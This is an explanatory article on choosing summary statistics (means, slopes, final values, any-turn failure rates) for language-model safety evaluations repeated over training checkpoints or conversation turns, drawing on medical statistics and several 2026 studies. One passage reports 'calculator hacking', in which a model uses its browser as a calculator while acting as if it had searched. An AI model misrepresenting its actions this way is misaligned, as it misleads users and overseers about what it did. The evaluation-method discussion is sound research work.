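# Choosing summary statistics for safety evaluations repeated over training checkpoints or dialogue turns

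## What a repeated safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation tests whether a language model does something its developers do not want, such as explaining how to build a weapon or recommending a drug dose to someone who refuses to see a doctor. In a repeated safety evaluation, researchers test for the same behaviour many times and keep the results in order. Each point in that order is called an occasion. Researchers in medicine and psychology have long used this kind of design, taking the same measurement from the same people at several visits to study how it changes.

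With language models, the occasions are usually checkpoints or turns. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved at one stage of training. Developers save many checkpoints during a training run, which is one complete training of a model from a given start and random seed. A turn is one model reply within a conversation, counted from the first. Evaluators compare checkpoints to learn what training did to the behaviour, and compare turns to learn what a long conversation does to it.

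### From a reply to a score

The smallest unit of data is one scored reply to a test item, usually a written prompt. The model produces the reply by sampling, which means drawing each next word, or piece of a word, from a list of candidates weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most likely candidate. At temperature zero the model should always take the most likely one, but a repeated test can still give different results. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran one checkpoint twice at temperature zero on 436 harmful requests. Only 63% of the replies were identical across the two runs, and the share of unsafe replies was 3.0% in one and 3.9% in the other, a difference of about four replies.

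Next the evaluator turns the reply into a number. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a scorer does this by comparing texts, having another model grade the reply, or using a custom scheme. Safety researchers mostly have a second language model judge the reply against a written rubric. The rubric may ask for pass or fail. Latif and colleagues' judge, for example, marks a reply unsafe if it gives substantive help with the harmful request. For training they used a graded rubric, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for complete fulfilment. A reply that essentially refuses but leaks a minor risky detail scores 2 on this rubric, whereas a pass/fail judge has to mark it either safe or unsafe.

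Some evaluations fall between the two. For *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 three-turn conversations in which a user describes a serious illness, says they will treat it themselves and keeps asking for medication advice. Their judge labels each reply SAFE, LEAKY (some relevant drug information, but nothing to act on) or UNSAFE. Two physicians independently labelled a sample of 400 conversations and then settled their disagreements. The judge's labels matched the physicians' final labels on 94.3% of replies. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), by contrast, scores each reply between −3 and 3 and counts anything below 2 as a failure, so a reply can score above zero and still fail.

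The failure rate is calculated from pass/fail scores and is the share of scored replies that show the unwanted behaviour. It depends on the judge as well as the model. When Latif and colleagues gave the same responses to three judges, one untuned model's failure rate was 50% with Claude Haiku as the judge, 33% with a GPT model and 28% with Claude Opus. The judges agreed much more closely on which checkpoints were worse, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. Switching judges partway through a series can therefore make the failure rate jump even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

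### The layout of the data

Once every reply has a score, the natural arrangement is a table with one row per test item or conversation and one column per occasion. Here is an invented example with four conversations, where 1 is a failure:

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging down the columns gives failure rates of 25%, 75% and 50% for the three turns. Each row gives the history of one conversation, and three of the four conversations contain at least one failure. The column averages alone are not enough to work out that count, because they do not show whether the same conversations failed each time.

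Real evaluations add dimensions to this table. Jamil and Schmitt tested eight models on their 500 conversations, which gives eight tables of 500 rows and three columns, or 12,000 scored replies. An evaluator may also draw several replies for each cell, or repeat the whole table under different random seeds. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, ran 50 conversations under each of 50 seeds for every model and opening prompt. They continued each one to depth 101, which is 51 model replies because depth also counts the simulated user's messages.

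A sampling seed fixes the random draws when the model writes a reply, and changing it takes little compute. A training seed fixes random choices made during training, such as the order of the data, so changing it means training the model again. Fifty sampling seeds show how much one model's replies vary, but not how a second training run would have turned out. Test items also add variation, since some prompts cause failures in almost any model and others in none. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US standards institute NIST, recommends explicit statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each item and divide the total variation among its sources.

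Some cells may be empty. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that Latif and colleagues tested, produced a final answer to only 765 of 1,200 prompts in one test set, and 140 of those answers were unsafe. The unsafe answers were 18.3% of all answers but 11.7% of all prompts. The lower figure wrongly treats missing answers as refusals.

### How turns differ from checkpoints

The two kinds of series fit the same table, but their columns arise in different ways. In a conversation, the model normally reads everything said so far, including its own replies, before it writes the next one, so a bad reply at turn 2 can help cause a bad reply at turn 3. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) call this "context pollution" in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* In their programming example, a user asked for code using one plotting method and later asked for a different method. The model carried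 over a setting from the first program and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when its earlier reply was removed from the context. Their study concerns the quality of answers, not safety, but unsafe content could carry over in the same way.

Salmani and Lewis offer more direct evidence. In their long conversations, the simulated user's messages became safer overall, according to the judge's labels, while the model's replies continued to get worse. They take this as a sign that the accumulated history matters, not just the latest message. But they warn that a harmless-looking message can still pursue a harmful aim, so the evidence is only suggestive.

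How much of this an evaluation can detect depends on its design. Jamil and Schmitt fixed the user's three messages in advance but kept each model's own replies in the conversation, so earlier replies could affect later ones. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the model receives a real recorded conversation up to each user message and writes one reply, which the next turn does not include. A rise in failures across those turns could come from the recorded conversation, but not from the model building on its own mistakes. In both designs, the user's request also changes from turn to turn, so a rise in failures at turn 2 may come from the longer conversation or from a question that is better at eliciting failures.

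Results from checkpoints in the same training run are not independent observations, because each checkpoint descends from the one before it and neighbours tend to behave alike. But testing one checkpoint does not affect the next, so the evaluator can load a checkpoint, give it each item in a new conversation, and come back a month later with more items or more samples. This is harder with dialogue turns, because a fresh sample of turn 8 requires either replaying the first seven turns or freezing them.

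Checkpoints also differ from turns in their spacing. Turns are consecutive, while the gaps between checkpoints depend on when the developers saved them and which ones the evaluator chose to look at. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints of a model called Pythia, and 11 of them fall within the first 512 of 143,000 training steps. For OLMo 3, a family of openly released models, the step count restarts at each stage of training, so there are three different checkpoints at step 1,000. Evaluators therefore have to define the horizontal axis before they can state a change "per step" or "per checkpoint".

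### An example: safety across the training of OLMo 3

Latif and colleagues tested twelve checkpoints of the OLMo 3 model with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Six come from two branches that start from the base model. The Instruct branch produces an ordinary assistant, and the Think branch produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each branch has a checkpoint after each of three training stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it learns from rewards. The remaining five checkpoints, named RL-Zero, come from reinforcement learning with different objectives, such as mathematics or code.

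The test items were harmful requests from two public collections, 1,200 from AILuminate and 436 from SORRY-Bench. Each checkpoint wrote one reply per item, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answer safe or unsafe. These are the failure rates, in per cent, for the two main branches:

| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
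| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| RL | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first stage. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports the same pattern in other models, where base checkpoints are permissive and their instruction-tuned counterparts refuse reliably. After that stage, DPO raised the failure rate in all four columns. RL then lowered it in three and raised it slightly in the fourth, so whether RL helped the Instruct branch depends on the prompt collection.

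Some gaps in the table could be variation between runs of the same test. On SORRY-Bench, the Instruct branch goes from 3.0% after SFT to 3.9% after RL, but the SFT checkpoint alone gave 3.0% and 3.9% on the two runs described above. The gap is therefore weak evidence that RL reduced safety. The AILuminate gap is stronger evidence, since the SFT checkpoint gave 4.8% and 5.4% on two runs of that test, both far below the 9.8% after RL.

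Think ends with a higher failure rate than Instruct on both collections, but Latif and colleagues caution that the branches differ in their training data and objectives, so the gap cannot show that learning to reason made the model less safe. Failure rates also differ widely among the RL-Zero checkpoints, which were trained on different tasks. On SORRY-Bench they range from 10.3% for the checkpoint trained to follow instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. These checkpoints have no order among themselves, so they do not form a series. The base model also received its prompts in a different format from the later checkpoints, which may account for some of the drop at the first stage.

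### Five statistical terms

On AILuminate, the Instruct branch has failure rates of 4.8%, 8.9% and 9.8% at the three stages after the base model. Their mean is 7.8%. Their regression slope, which is the steepness of the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line, is +2.5 percentage points per stage.

Each rate is an estimate, because another 1,200 prompts of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a failure rate *p* from *n* independent items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 0.9 percentage points for a rate of 9.8% and 1,200 items. The formula assumes independence, which a series often lacks.

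A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, built by a method that produces a range containing the true value in 95% of repetitions. In simple cases it extends about two standard errors to each side. The interval for the 9.8% estimate is roughly 8.1% to 11.5%.

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. On SORRY-Bench, the final Think checkpoint's failure rate was 3.7 points higher than the final Instruct checkpoint's, with a p-value of 0.009. Latif and colleagues calculated this p-value from the prompts on which exactly one of the two checkpoints failed. If the checkpoints were equally safe, each of those failures would be equally likely to come from either one, like the toss of a fair coin, and a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur about nine times in a thousand. This does not mean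 there is a 0.9% chance that the checkpoints are equally safe, which is a common misreading.

### Many numbers, one decision

Someone usually has to make a decision based on the results, such as whether to release a checkpoint or let a chatbot discuss medication. Because the series holds many numbers, the evaluator reduces it to a summary measure, one number computed from the whole series. Any such measure leaves out some information. A level measure summarises how much of the behaviour there is, and a trend measure summarises how it changes across occasions.

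Across all eight models, Jamil and Schmitt found failure rates of 26.4%, 63.0% and 53.1% at the three turns of the medication conversations. The mean is 47.5%, and it would be the same if the order of the rates were reversed. The change from the first turn to the last is +26.7 points, which doesn't reflect the peak at the second turn. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply is 71.6%, which counts a conversation with one unsafe reply the same as a conversation with three.

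Even after choosing a summary, an evaluator can change the result by choosing where the series starts. The slope for the Instruct branch on AILuminate is +2.5 points per stage without the base model, but −7.3 with the base model's 35.4% included. A developer would conclude that training was making the model less safe only if the base model was left out.

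## Deciding whether the question is about level, change or timing

In *Analysis of serial measurements in medical research*, Matthews, Altman and colleagues (1990) recommended a two-stage method for comparing two groups of patients when each patient has been measured many times. The researcher first picks a summary that fits the question, such as a rate of change, and calculates it for each patient. The researcher then compares these summaries with simple statistical methods, as though they were the raw data.

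Martin Bland's textbook *An Introduction to Medical Statistics* (2015; extract on the University of York website) gives a worked example. Fourteen AIDS patients, nine who absorbed fat poorly and five who absorbed it normally, took the drug zidovudine, and researchers measured the amount in each patient's blood 12 times over six hours. Bland reduces each patient's 12 measurements to the area under the line joining them (the "area under the curve"), which reflects the patient's total exposure to the drug. He then compares the nine poor absorbers' areas with those of the other five. Exposure among the poor absorbers was about 61% of exposure among the others (95% confidence interval 38% to 99%).

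In a dialogue evaluation, each conversation corresponds to a patient. If the question is about a training method, each training run corresponds to a patient, so twenty checkpoints from one run give only one number for the second stage. MedCalc's *Analysis of Serial Measurements*, a guide from a statistical software company, likewise states that the sample size is the number of subjects, regardless of how many measurements each one has.

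An evaluator can summarise each conversation and then average the results, or average the conversations at each turn and then summarise. If no scores are missing, both orders give the same mean and slope, but not the same maximum. In Jamil and Schmitt's data, with a failure counted as 1, the highest turn average is 63.0%, while the average of each conversation's maximum is 71.6%.

Reducing a series to one number can discard information or make the result sensitive to a single observation. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes fitting a slope to each rat's performance on three successive days, and warns that one slip can change a rat's slope dramatically. Many dialogue evaluations also have only three turns, and if the turns are equally spaced, the middle one has no effect on the slope.

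### The problem with testing every occasion

A common alternative is to run a separate test at each time point and mark those where the groups differ significantly. Matthews and colleagues objected that this can be statistically invalid and may not answer the medical question. Bland adds that each test uses only a small part of the data, so it may miss a real difference. He also considers it misleading to ask when a difference "becomes significant", because with more patients the same difference might be significant at an earlier time point.

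Successive measurements of the same subject also tend to be similar. According to MedCalc's guide, measuring every minute instead of every thirty minutes would therefore produce many more significant results but hardly any more information. The average curve can mislead too. If half of all conversations become unsafe at turn 2 and the other half at turn 6, the average curve rises in two steps, even though each conversation changes only once.

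*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares safety scores between every pair of its three turns. The median score, where higher is safer, falls from about 9.5 to 6.5 and then to 5.5, and all the comparisons give p-values below 0.001. The p-values show that the turns differ, but the medians are more useful to a developer because they show that most of the fall comes at the first follow-up question. Recording the turn at which each conversation first drops below a chosen score would measure the timing directly.

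Matthews and colleagues drew up a table that pairs questions with summaries, and a research unit in Cambridge reproduces it in MRC CBU's *Using summary measures for repeated observations*. The table distinguishes peaked data, which move away from a starting value and come back towards it, from growth data, which keep moving in one direction. In slightly simplified wording:

| Type of data | Question | Summary |
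|---|---|---|
| Peaked | Is the overall value the same in different groups? | Mean, or area under the curve if the intervals are unequal |
| Peaked | Does the highest or lowest value differ? | Maximum or minimum |
| Peaked | Does the time of the highest or lowest value differ? | Time to maximum or minimum |
| Growth | Does the rate of change differ? | Regression slope |
| Growth | Does the eventual value differ? | Final value, or the difference or percentage change from first to last |
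| Growth | Does one group respond later? | Time to reach a particular value |

One study may need more than one kind of summary. *Menopausal hormone therapy, blood thrombogenicity, and development of white matter hyperintensities* tracked these hyperintensities, which are visible on brain scans, in women over 48 months. The researchers fitted a slope for each woman and tested whether the slopes differed from zero and between treatments. For 14 markers of cell activation in the same women, they used each woman's average across visits instead.

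### Four series over five turns

The following invented failure rates, in per cent, show how much the choice matters. Each row is the series for one model.

| Series | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Mean | Slope per turn | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 10 | +4 | 18 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
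| D | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | +2 | 12 |

Series A, B and D have the same mean, although A never changes, B worsens at every turn and D worsens only once. The slope separates those three but is the same for C as for A, even though C fails three times as often. It also wrongly suggests that D is still getting worse. The line fitted to D runs through 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, but the actual rate has been flat since turn 2.

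The mean and the slope can disagree because they describe different properties of the fitted line. Write the line as *a* + *bt*, where *t* is the number of the occasion, *a* is the intercept and *b* is the slope. Least squares chooses *a* and *b* to minimise Σ(*yₜ* − *a* − *bt*)², where *yₜ* is the failure rate at occasion *t*. At the minimum, the derivative of this sum with respect to *a* must be zero, which requires

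Σ(*yₜ* − *a* − *bt*) = 0.

Dividing by the number of occasions and rearranging gives

mean failure rate = intercept + slope × mean occasion.

With five turns, the mean occasion is 3. The equation is 10 = 10 + 0 × 3 for A, 10 = −2 + 4 × 3 for B, and 10 = 4 + 2 × 3 for D. (B's intercept of −2% is the line's value at a nonexistent turn 0.) A steeper slope can leave the mean unchanged if the intercept falls to compensate. Adding 20 points to every rate in A produces C, whose mean is 20 points higher and whose slope is still zero.

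Neither the mean failure rate nor the slope determines the other, but a low mean limits how steep the slope can be because failure rates can't be negative. With a mean of 10% over five turns, the steepest possible slope is +10 points per turn, for a model that never fails until turn 5 and then fails half the time.

### From a decision to an estimand

The choice between these summaries depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. Medical statisticians call what a study is meant to estimate its estimand. ICH, the international body that harmonises rules for drug trials, asks researchers in its guideline to fit the statistical analysis to the estimand. Drury et al. (2025), in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*, say a full definition has to specify the population, the treatments, the endpoint, the summary measure, and how to handle events that interrupt the planned course, such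 as a patient stopping treatment. A user abandoning a conversation after two turns is a similar event, and the evaluator has to decide how to interpret the missing turns.

When a developer is deciding whether to release a checkpoint, the estimand is that checkpoint's own failure rate. An average that includes earlier checkpoints would count failures from models that users will never use. If the five columns above were checkpoints instead of turns, B would be a worse candidate for release than A or D, because its final failure rate is 18%, compared with 10% for A and 12% for D. The right estimand also depends on the intended use. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) distinguishes a model's average value over the whole target population from its value in a given context. The population average is suited to choosing one model for everybody, while the value in context is suited to choosing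 a model for a specific use, such as medical questions.

Whether to stop a training run is a question about change from a baseline. A developer who wants to know if training is making a model less safe can subtract the failure rate at the start from the current rate, which gives +16 points for B and +10 for D. The developer has to state the baseline because the choice of baseline can determine whether the change is positive or negative, as it did for OLMo 3.

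Expected harm in use depends on how many people reach each turn. Suppose 100 users start a conversation, and 50 remain at turn 2, 30 at turn 3, 20 at turn 4 and 10 at turn 5. They receive 210 replies in total. Series A produces 21 failures, D about 15 and B about 13, although all three have the same unweighted mean. B has the steepest slope but does the least harm, because most users leave before its failure rate gets high. If all 100 users stayed for five turns, each series would produce 50 failures. The calculation assumes that users who leave early are as likely to meet a failure at a given turn as those who stay. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) likewise treats a score weighted by deployment as a separate target from a model's ordinary results.

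Some failures, such as giving working instructions for a weapon, are bad enough that one is too many. The estimand is then the any-turn failure rate, the share of conversations with at least one failure. *TRACE* (2026) argues that small risks can accumulate over a long interaction, using the fact that this rate cannot exceed the sum of the rates at the individual turns. For A the upper limit is 50%, which the rate reaches if no conversation fails more than once. If the same conversations fail at every turn, the rate is 10%.

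Limiting the length of conversations is a decision about timing. If the developer wants to keep the failure rate at each turn at or below 10%, it can allow three turns with B and one with D. A needs no limit, but C's failure rate is already above 10% on the first turn.

| Decision | Estimand | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the last checkpoint | Its failure rate | 10% | 18% | 30% | 12% |
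| Stop the training run | Change since the first checkpoint, in points | 0 | +16 | 0 | +10 |
| Allow general use | Expected failures per 100 conversations, with the drop-off above | 21 | 12.6 | 63 | 15.2 |
| Rule out an intolerable failure | Any-turn failure rate (possible range) | 10–50% | 18–50% | 30–100% | 12–50% |
| Limit conversation length | First turn with a rate above 10% | None | 4 | 1 | 2 |

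### Estimating the level of harm in real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI try to measure, before a model's release, how often it can be expected to fail in use. They draw user messages at random from real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, keep each conversation up to the chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gives a rate per 100,000 assistant turns. Every eligible user message has the same chance of selection, so a conversation with ten messages counts ten times as much as a conversation with one.

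After release, the researchers applied the same checks to real traffic. Over 60 comparisons across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the largest error for GPT-5.4 was serious. "Calculator hacking" was predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 turns and actually occurred at 35.2. In this behavior, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall, because many of the rates barely changed.

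Williams and colleagues also checked whether the simulation predicted the direction of change from one release to the next. Among types of disallowed content whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, while predictions from a set of prompts chosen because they had caused failures before were right in 7. A good estimate of level did not guarantee a good estimate of change. For sexual content, the simulation predicted a rate of 92 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, fairly close to the actual 110, but it predicted a fall from the previous model and the rate rose. For hateful content, the prediction was further off in proportion, at 25 against an actual 39, but the direction was right.

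The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so the simulation doesn't capture how users respond to it. But in preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) objects more generally that "a benchmark score is not a deployment estimand", because users adapt to a system once they have it.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses an invented example to show that a comparison between two models can reverse when users adapt their requests to the replies they get. Both models fail on 10% of routine writing requests, but on difficult requests the old model fails 70% of the time and the new one 30%. Everyone starts with a routine request. The new model more often gives excellent replies, which encourage users to try something difficult next. At turn 2 it therefore gets mostly difficult requests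 and fails 27.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the old model. In live use the new model has a higher average failure rate and a steeper rise, even though it fails less often on any fixed set of requests that includes difficult ones. Li treats performance on the same prompts and performance on the prompts each model attracts as two different estimands. The example concerns usefulness, but a safety evaluator who sees failures rise in live conversations would also need to check whether users' requests had changed.

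### Several summaries of one series

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, define several summaries of the same data. "Regression" here means a change that breaks something that used to work, not a regression slope. They gave six models 542 programming tasks, each followed by seven requests to extend or reorganise the code. After every turn, they reran the original tests to check whether the code still did what it did at first.

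Their basic measure is the share of tests passed at each turn. From it they calculate the change from turn 1 to turn 8, the share of tasks that end worse than they began, and a survival rate. The survival rate covers only tasks that a model solved fully at turn 1, and counts how many still pass at least half their tests at a later turn. Subtracting the pass rates from 100% gives these failure rates for four of the models:

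| Model | Turn 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Change from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 20.1 | 24.1 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 25.1 | 25.2 | 27.6 | +17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 37.2 | 50.5 | 40.7 | 36.2 | 33.5 | 40.3 | 42.1 | +14.8 |
| DS-R1-Distill-32B | 22.5 | 28.7 | 75.3 | 52.4 | 48.6 | 43.2 | 50.1 | 48.3 | +25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9 | 37.0 | 50.5 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 68.4 | +44.5 |

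Qwen3 does better than GPT-4o on change from the first turn to the last. But it fails more tests at every turn, so a programmer choosing between them on these results would want GPT-4o. For DS-R1, the change from first to last misses the most striking part of the series, the jump to 75.3% at turn 3. That series is closer to Matthews and colleagues' peaked type, so its maximum is worth reporting.

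Averages over tasks also hide losses on individual tasks. Among the tasks that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 solved fully at turn 1, the median task still passed every test at turn 8, but between 46% and 48% had stopped passing at least one test by then. Someone maintaining a single program would care about that percentage.

The timing is harder to interpret. Five of the six models had their largest loss at turn 2 or turn 3, when the user asked for error handling and then for support for more kinds of input. The requests came in the same order in every task, so the effect of conversation length can't be separated from the effect of the type of request. If the type of request causes the loss, a shorter conversation would not protect a user who asks for error handling straight away.

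*SaFeR-Steer*, which trains models to stay safe over several turns, applies the same approach to safety. Its evaluation reports the share of dialogues with any unsafe reply, the share in which every turn passes, the average of each dialogue's worst safety score, the failure rate at the final turn, and the share of dialogues with no failure through turn 8. The training improved all five measures, so the choice between them matters little for the conclusion, whereas for GPT-4o and Qwen3 the choice of measure determines which model looks better.

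### Choosing between trend and level

The main argument for a trend measure is that it can give early warning. At turn 2, series B has a failure rate of 6%, below A's 10%, but the rate has already tripled. If it kept rising by 4 points per turn, B would reach C's 30% at turn 8. Such a forecast is reliable only if the trend continues. Llama's failure rate in the programming study stayed near 52% from turn 4 to turn 7 and then jumped by 16 points, which a slope fitted to those four turns would not have predicted.

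A trend measure also uses each model as its own baseline, which removes any error that stays constant across the series. If a strict judge adds five points to every failure rate, the mean rises by five points and the slope doesn't change. This helps when judges differ in strictness, as Latif and colleagues' three judges did. But a judge that misses half of all failures would turn B into 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, halving both its mean and its slope.

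Baselines can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within a deployment than between consecutive deployments, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. A developer who compares one week before a release with one week after it could mistake such variation for an effect of the new model.

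The argument for a level measure is that harm depends on how much failure there is. Series C harms more people than B at every turn, even though its slope is zero. Measures of consistency can also miss a high level of failure. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from patients' questions, scores how much the quality of a model's answers varies within one conversation, on the grounds that a patient cannot know which answers to trust. A model that answered wrongly at every turn would get a perfect consistency score. The benchmark also reports the average quality and the share of wrong answers at each turn, which would expose such a model.

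One estimand is enough for most of the decisions above. A developer needs both level and change when the series will continue past the last observation, for example when training is unfinished or users will hold longer conversations than the evaluators tested. The current level shows how much harm the model would do now, and the change gives some indication of what later levels will be. The developer can set a separate limit on each, such as a final failure rate of at most 15% and a rise of at most 5 percentage points since the start. Series A meets both limits, B breaks both, C breaks only the limit on level, and D breaks only the limit on change.

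## Computing means, failure rates and time to first failure

Level measures differ in which cells of the score table they include and how much they weight each one. In the formulas below, *yₜ* is again the failure rate at occasion *t*, and *T* is the number of occasions.

### The mean and the area under the curve

The mean failure rate is

mean = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*_T) / *T*.

The mean gives every occasion the same weight. Because it uses all the scores, it usually varies less from one test to the next than the rate at a single occasion. However, it doesn't show where in the series the failures occur, as series A, B and D in the earlier example illustrate.

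When conversations differ in length, the evaluator can either pool all the replies or average the conversations' unsafe-reply rates. Suppose one conversation has ten replies, five of them unsafe, and another has two replies, both safe. Pooling gives 5 unsafe replies out of 12, or 42%. Averaging the two conversations' rates, 50% and 0%, gives 25%. The pooled figure is the chance that a randomly chosen reply is unsafe, while the average weights each conversation equally so that long ones don't dominate the result.

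Checkpoints raise a different problem, because the gaps between them are often uneven. A plain mean then gives most weight to the stretch of training where the developers saved most often. The area under the curve, which Bland used for drug levels in the blood, corrects for this. If *tᵢ* is the training step of checkpoint *i* and *yᵢ* is its failure rate, then

area = Σ (*tᵢ*₊₁ − *tᵢ*) × (*yᵢ* + *yᵢ*₊₁) / 2.

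Dividing by the total number of steps turns the area back into a percentage. Suppose the failure rate is 40% at step 0, 20% at step 1,000, and 10% at steps 2,000 and 10,000. The plain mean is 20%. The three terms of the sum are 30,000, 15,000 and 80,000, and their total divided by 10,000 steps is 12.5%. This lower figure weights the long final interval by its length, but it relies on the assumption that the rate stayed at 10% for 8,000 steps in which nobody tested the model.

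For turns, the plain mean is better than the area formula. Turns are evenly spaced and nothing happens between them, yet the area formula gives the first and last turns half the weight of the others. For series D, which starts low and then stays flat, the area formula gives 10.75%, while the plain mean is 10%.

### Averages over a ten-turn conversation

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) used conversation means to compare three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini). A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios in which a user seeks emotional support, each with ten fixed user messages. Each model went through every scenario five times, giving 70 conversations per model. Another language model scored each reply on six qualities from 1 to 10, with 10 the best.

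The average score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 8.93 for o4-mini and 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. The score for giving safe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.39 and 9.28 across the same models. Most scenarios calm down at the end, and scores in turns 8 to 10 routinely returned to 9 or 10, so including these turns in the average could hide differences from the middle of the conversation. Keeman and Keeman therefore repeated the comparison using only turns 4 to 7, when the user presses for advice and grows more attached to the chatbot. The differences between the models were about the same or larger.

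This check misses some of the lowest scores, which fall outside turns 4 to 7. In a scenario about a 17-year-old who self-harms, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis averages 6.76 over the conversation but only 3.6 at turns 2 and 3. In a scenario about a lonely retiree, its score falls from 10 at turn 1 to 4 at turn 8. At turn 1 the user had not yet said anything that pointed to a crisis, and scores like this 10 raise the mean without giving the evaluator any information about the model.

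The exact figures need some caution because the first author's company makes the scoring tool, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human experts.

### The worst occasion

A measure that picks up such low points is the worst occasion:

worst = max(*y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*_T),

or the minimum if higher scores are better. It suits behaviour where a single lapse can do the harm. It does not show how long the lapse lasted, so Keeman and Keeman suggest also counting how many turns in a row a model gives unsafe advice. In a scenario with a manipulative user, o4-mini's advice scored 5 or lower, their line for unsafe advice, for seven consecutive turns. Its mean over all ten turns was 5.84, which is on the safe side of the line.

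The highest of several estimates also tends to be too high. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10% at every turn, and the evaluator tests 100 conversations of five turns. By chance, each turn's observed rate will typically be about 3 points away from 10%. If the turns vary independently, the highest of the five will average about 13.5%. With 20 turns it will average about 16%, although the model is no worse. Comparing the worst occasions of two series is therefore fair only if both have the same number of occasions and similar numbers of conversations.

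### The final value

The final value is simply *y*_T. In a conversation it rewards a model that recovers by the end, and ignores everything before that.

*SaFeR-Steer* shows how much this can matter. Before the additional safety training, the smaller of its two models gave an unsafe reply at the final turn in 55.7% of dialogues, and at some turn in 82.1%. After the training, the figures were 2.6% and 32.2%. The training therefore reduced the final-turn failure rate by 95%, but reduced the share of dialogues with any unsafe reply by only 61%.

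*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) compared two scoring rules. The benchmark has 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. Of these, 419 have several turns, nearly always three. Each conversation has a checklist of things a good response should do, such as directing the user to a suitable crisis service. Three language models vote on whether a response meets each item, and the score is the weighted share of items met.

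The benchmark scores only the final reply. Rein and colleagues argue that an item met only in an earlier reply does not help the user. This is debatable, since a user who received a helpline number in the first reply still has it two turns later. Rein and colleagues also examined a sample of conversations in which the model recognised the crisis but missed a recommended resource. In 21% of the multi-turn conversations in this sample, an earlier reply had offered a route to human help that the final reply left out.

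The alternative rule gives credit for an item if any reply meets it, except that a response counts as harmless only if every reply is harmless. Rein and colleagues report that this rule marks an additional 13.5% of items as met. In their detailed check of 1,500 judgements, the rule changed 202, which is also 13.5%, but that total includes changes in both directions. Of these, 193 went from "not met" to "met" and 9 went the other way, for a net gain of 12.3%.

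Rein and colleagues then compared both rules with the judgements of three clinicians, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.810 when the judges scored the final turn and 0.612 when they gave credit for any turn. The clinicians were told to grade the final reply, so judges who follow the same rule will naturally agree with them more, and the higher kappa is not strong support for final-turn scoring. Rein and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a fair test would need labels collected without favouring either rule, such as labels for every turn.

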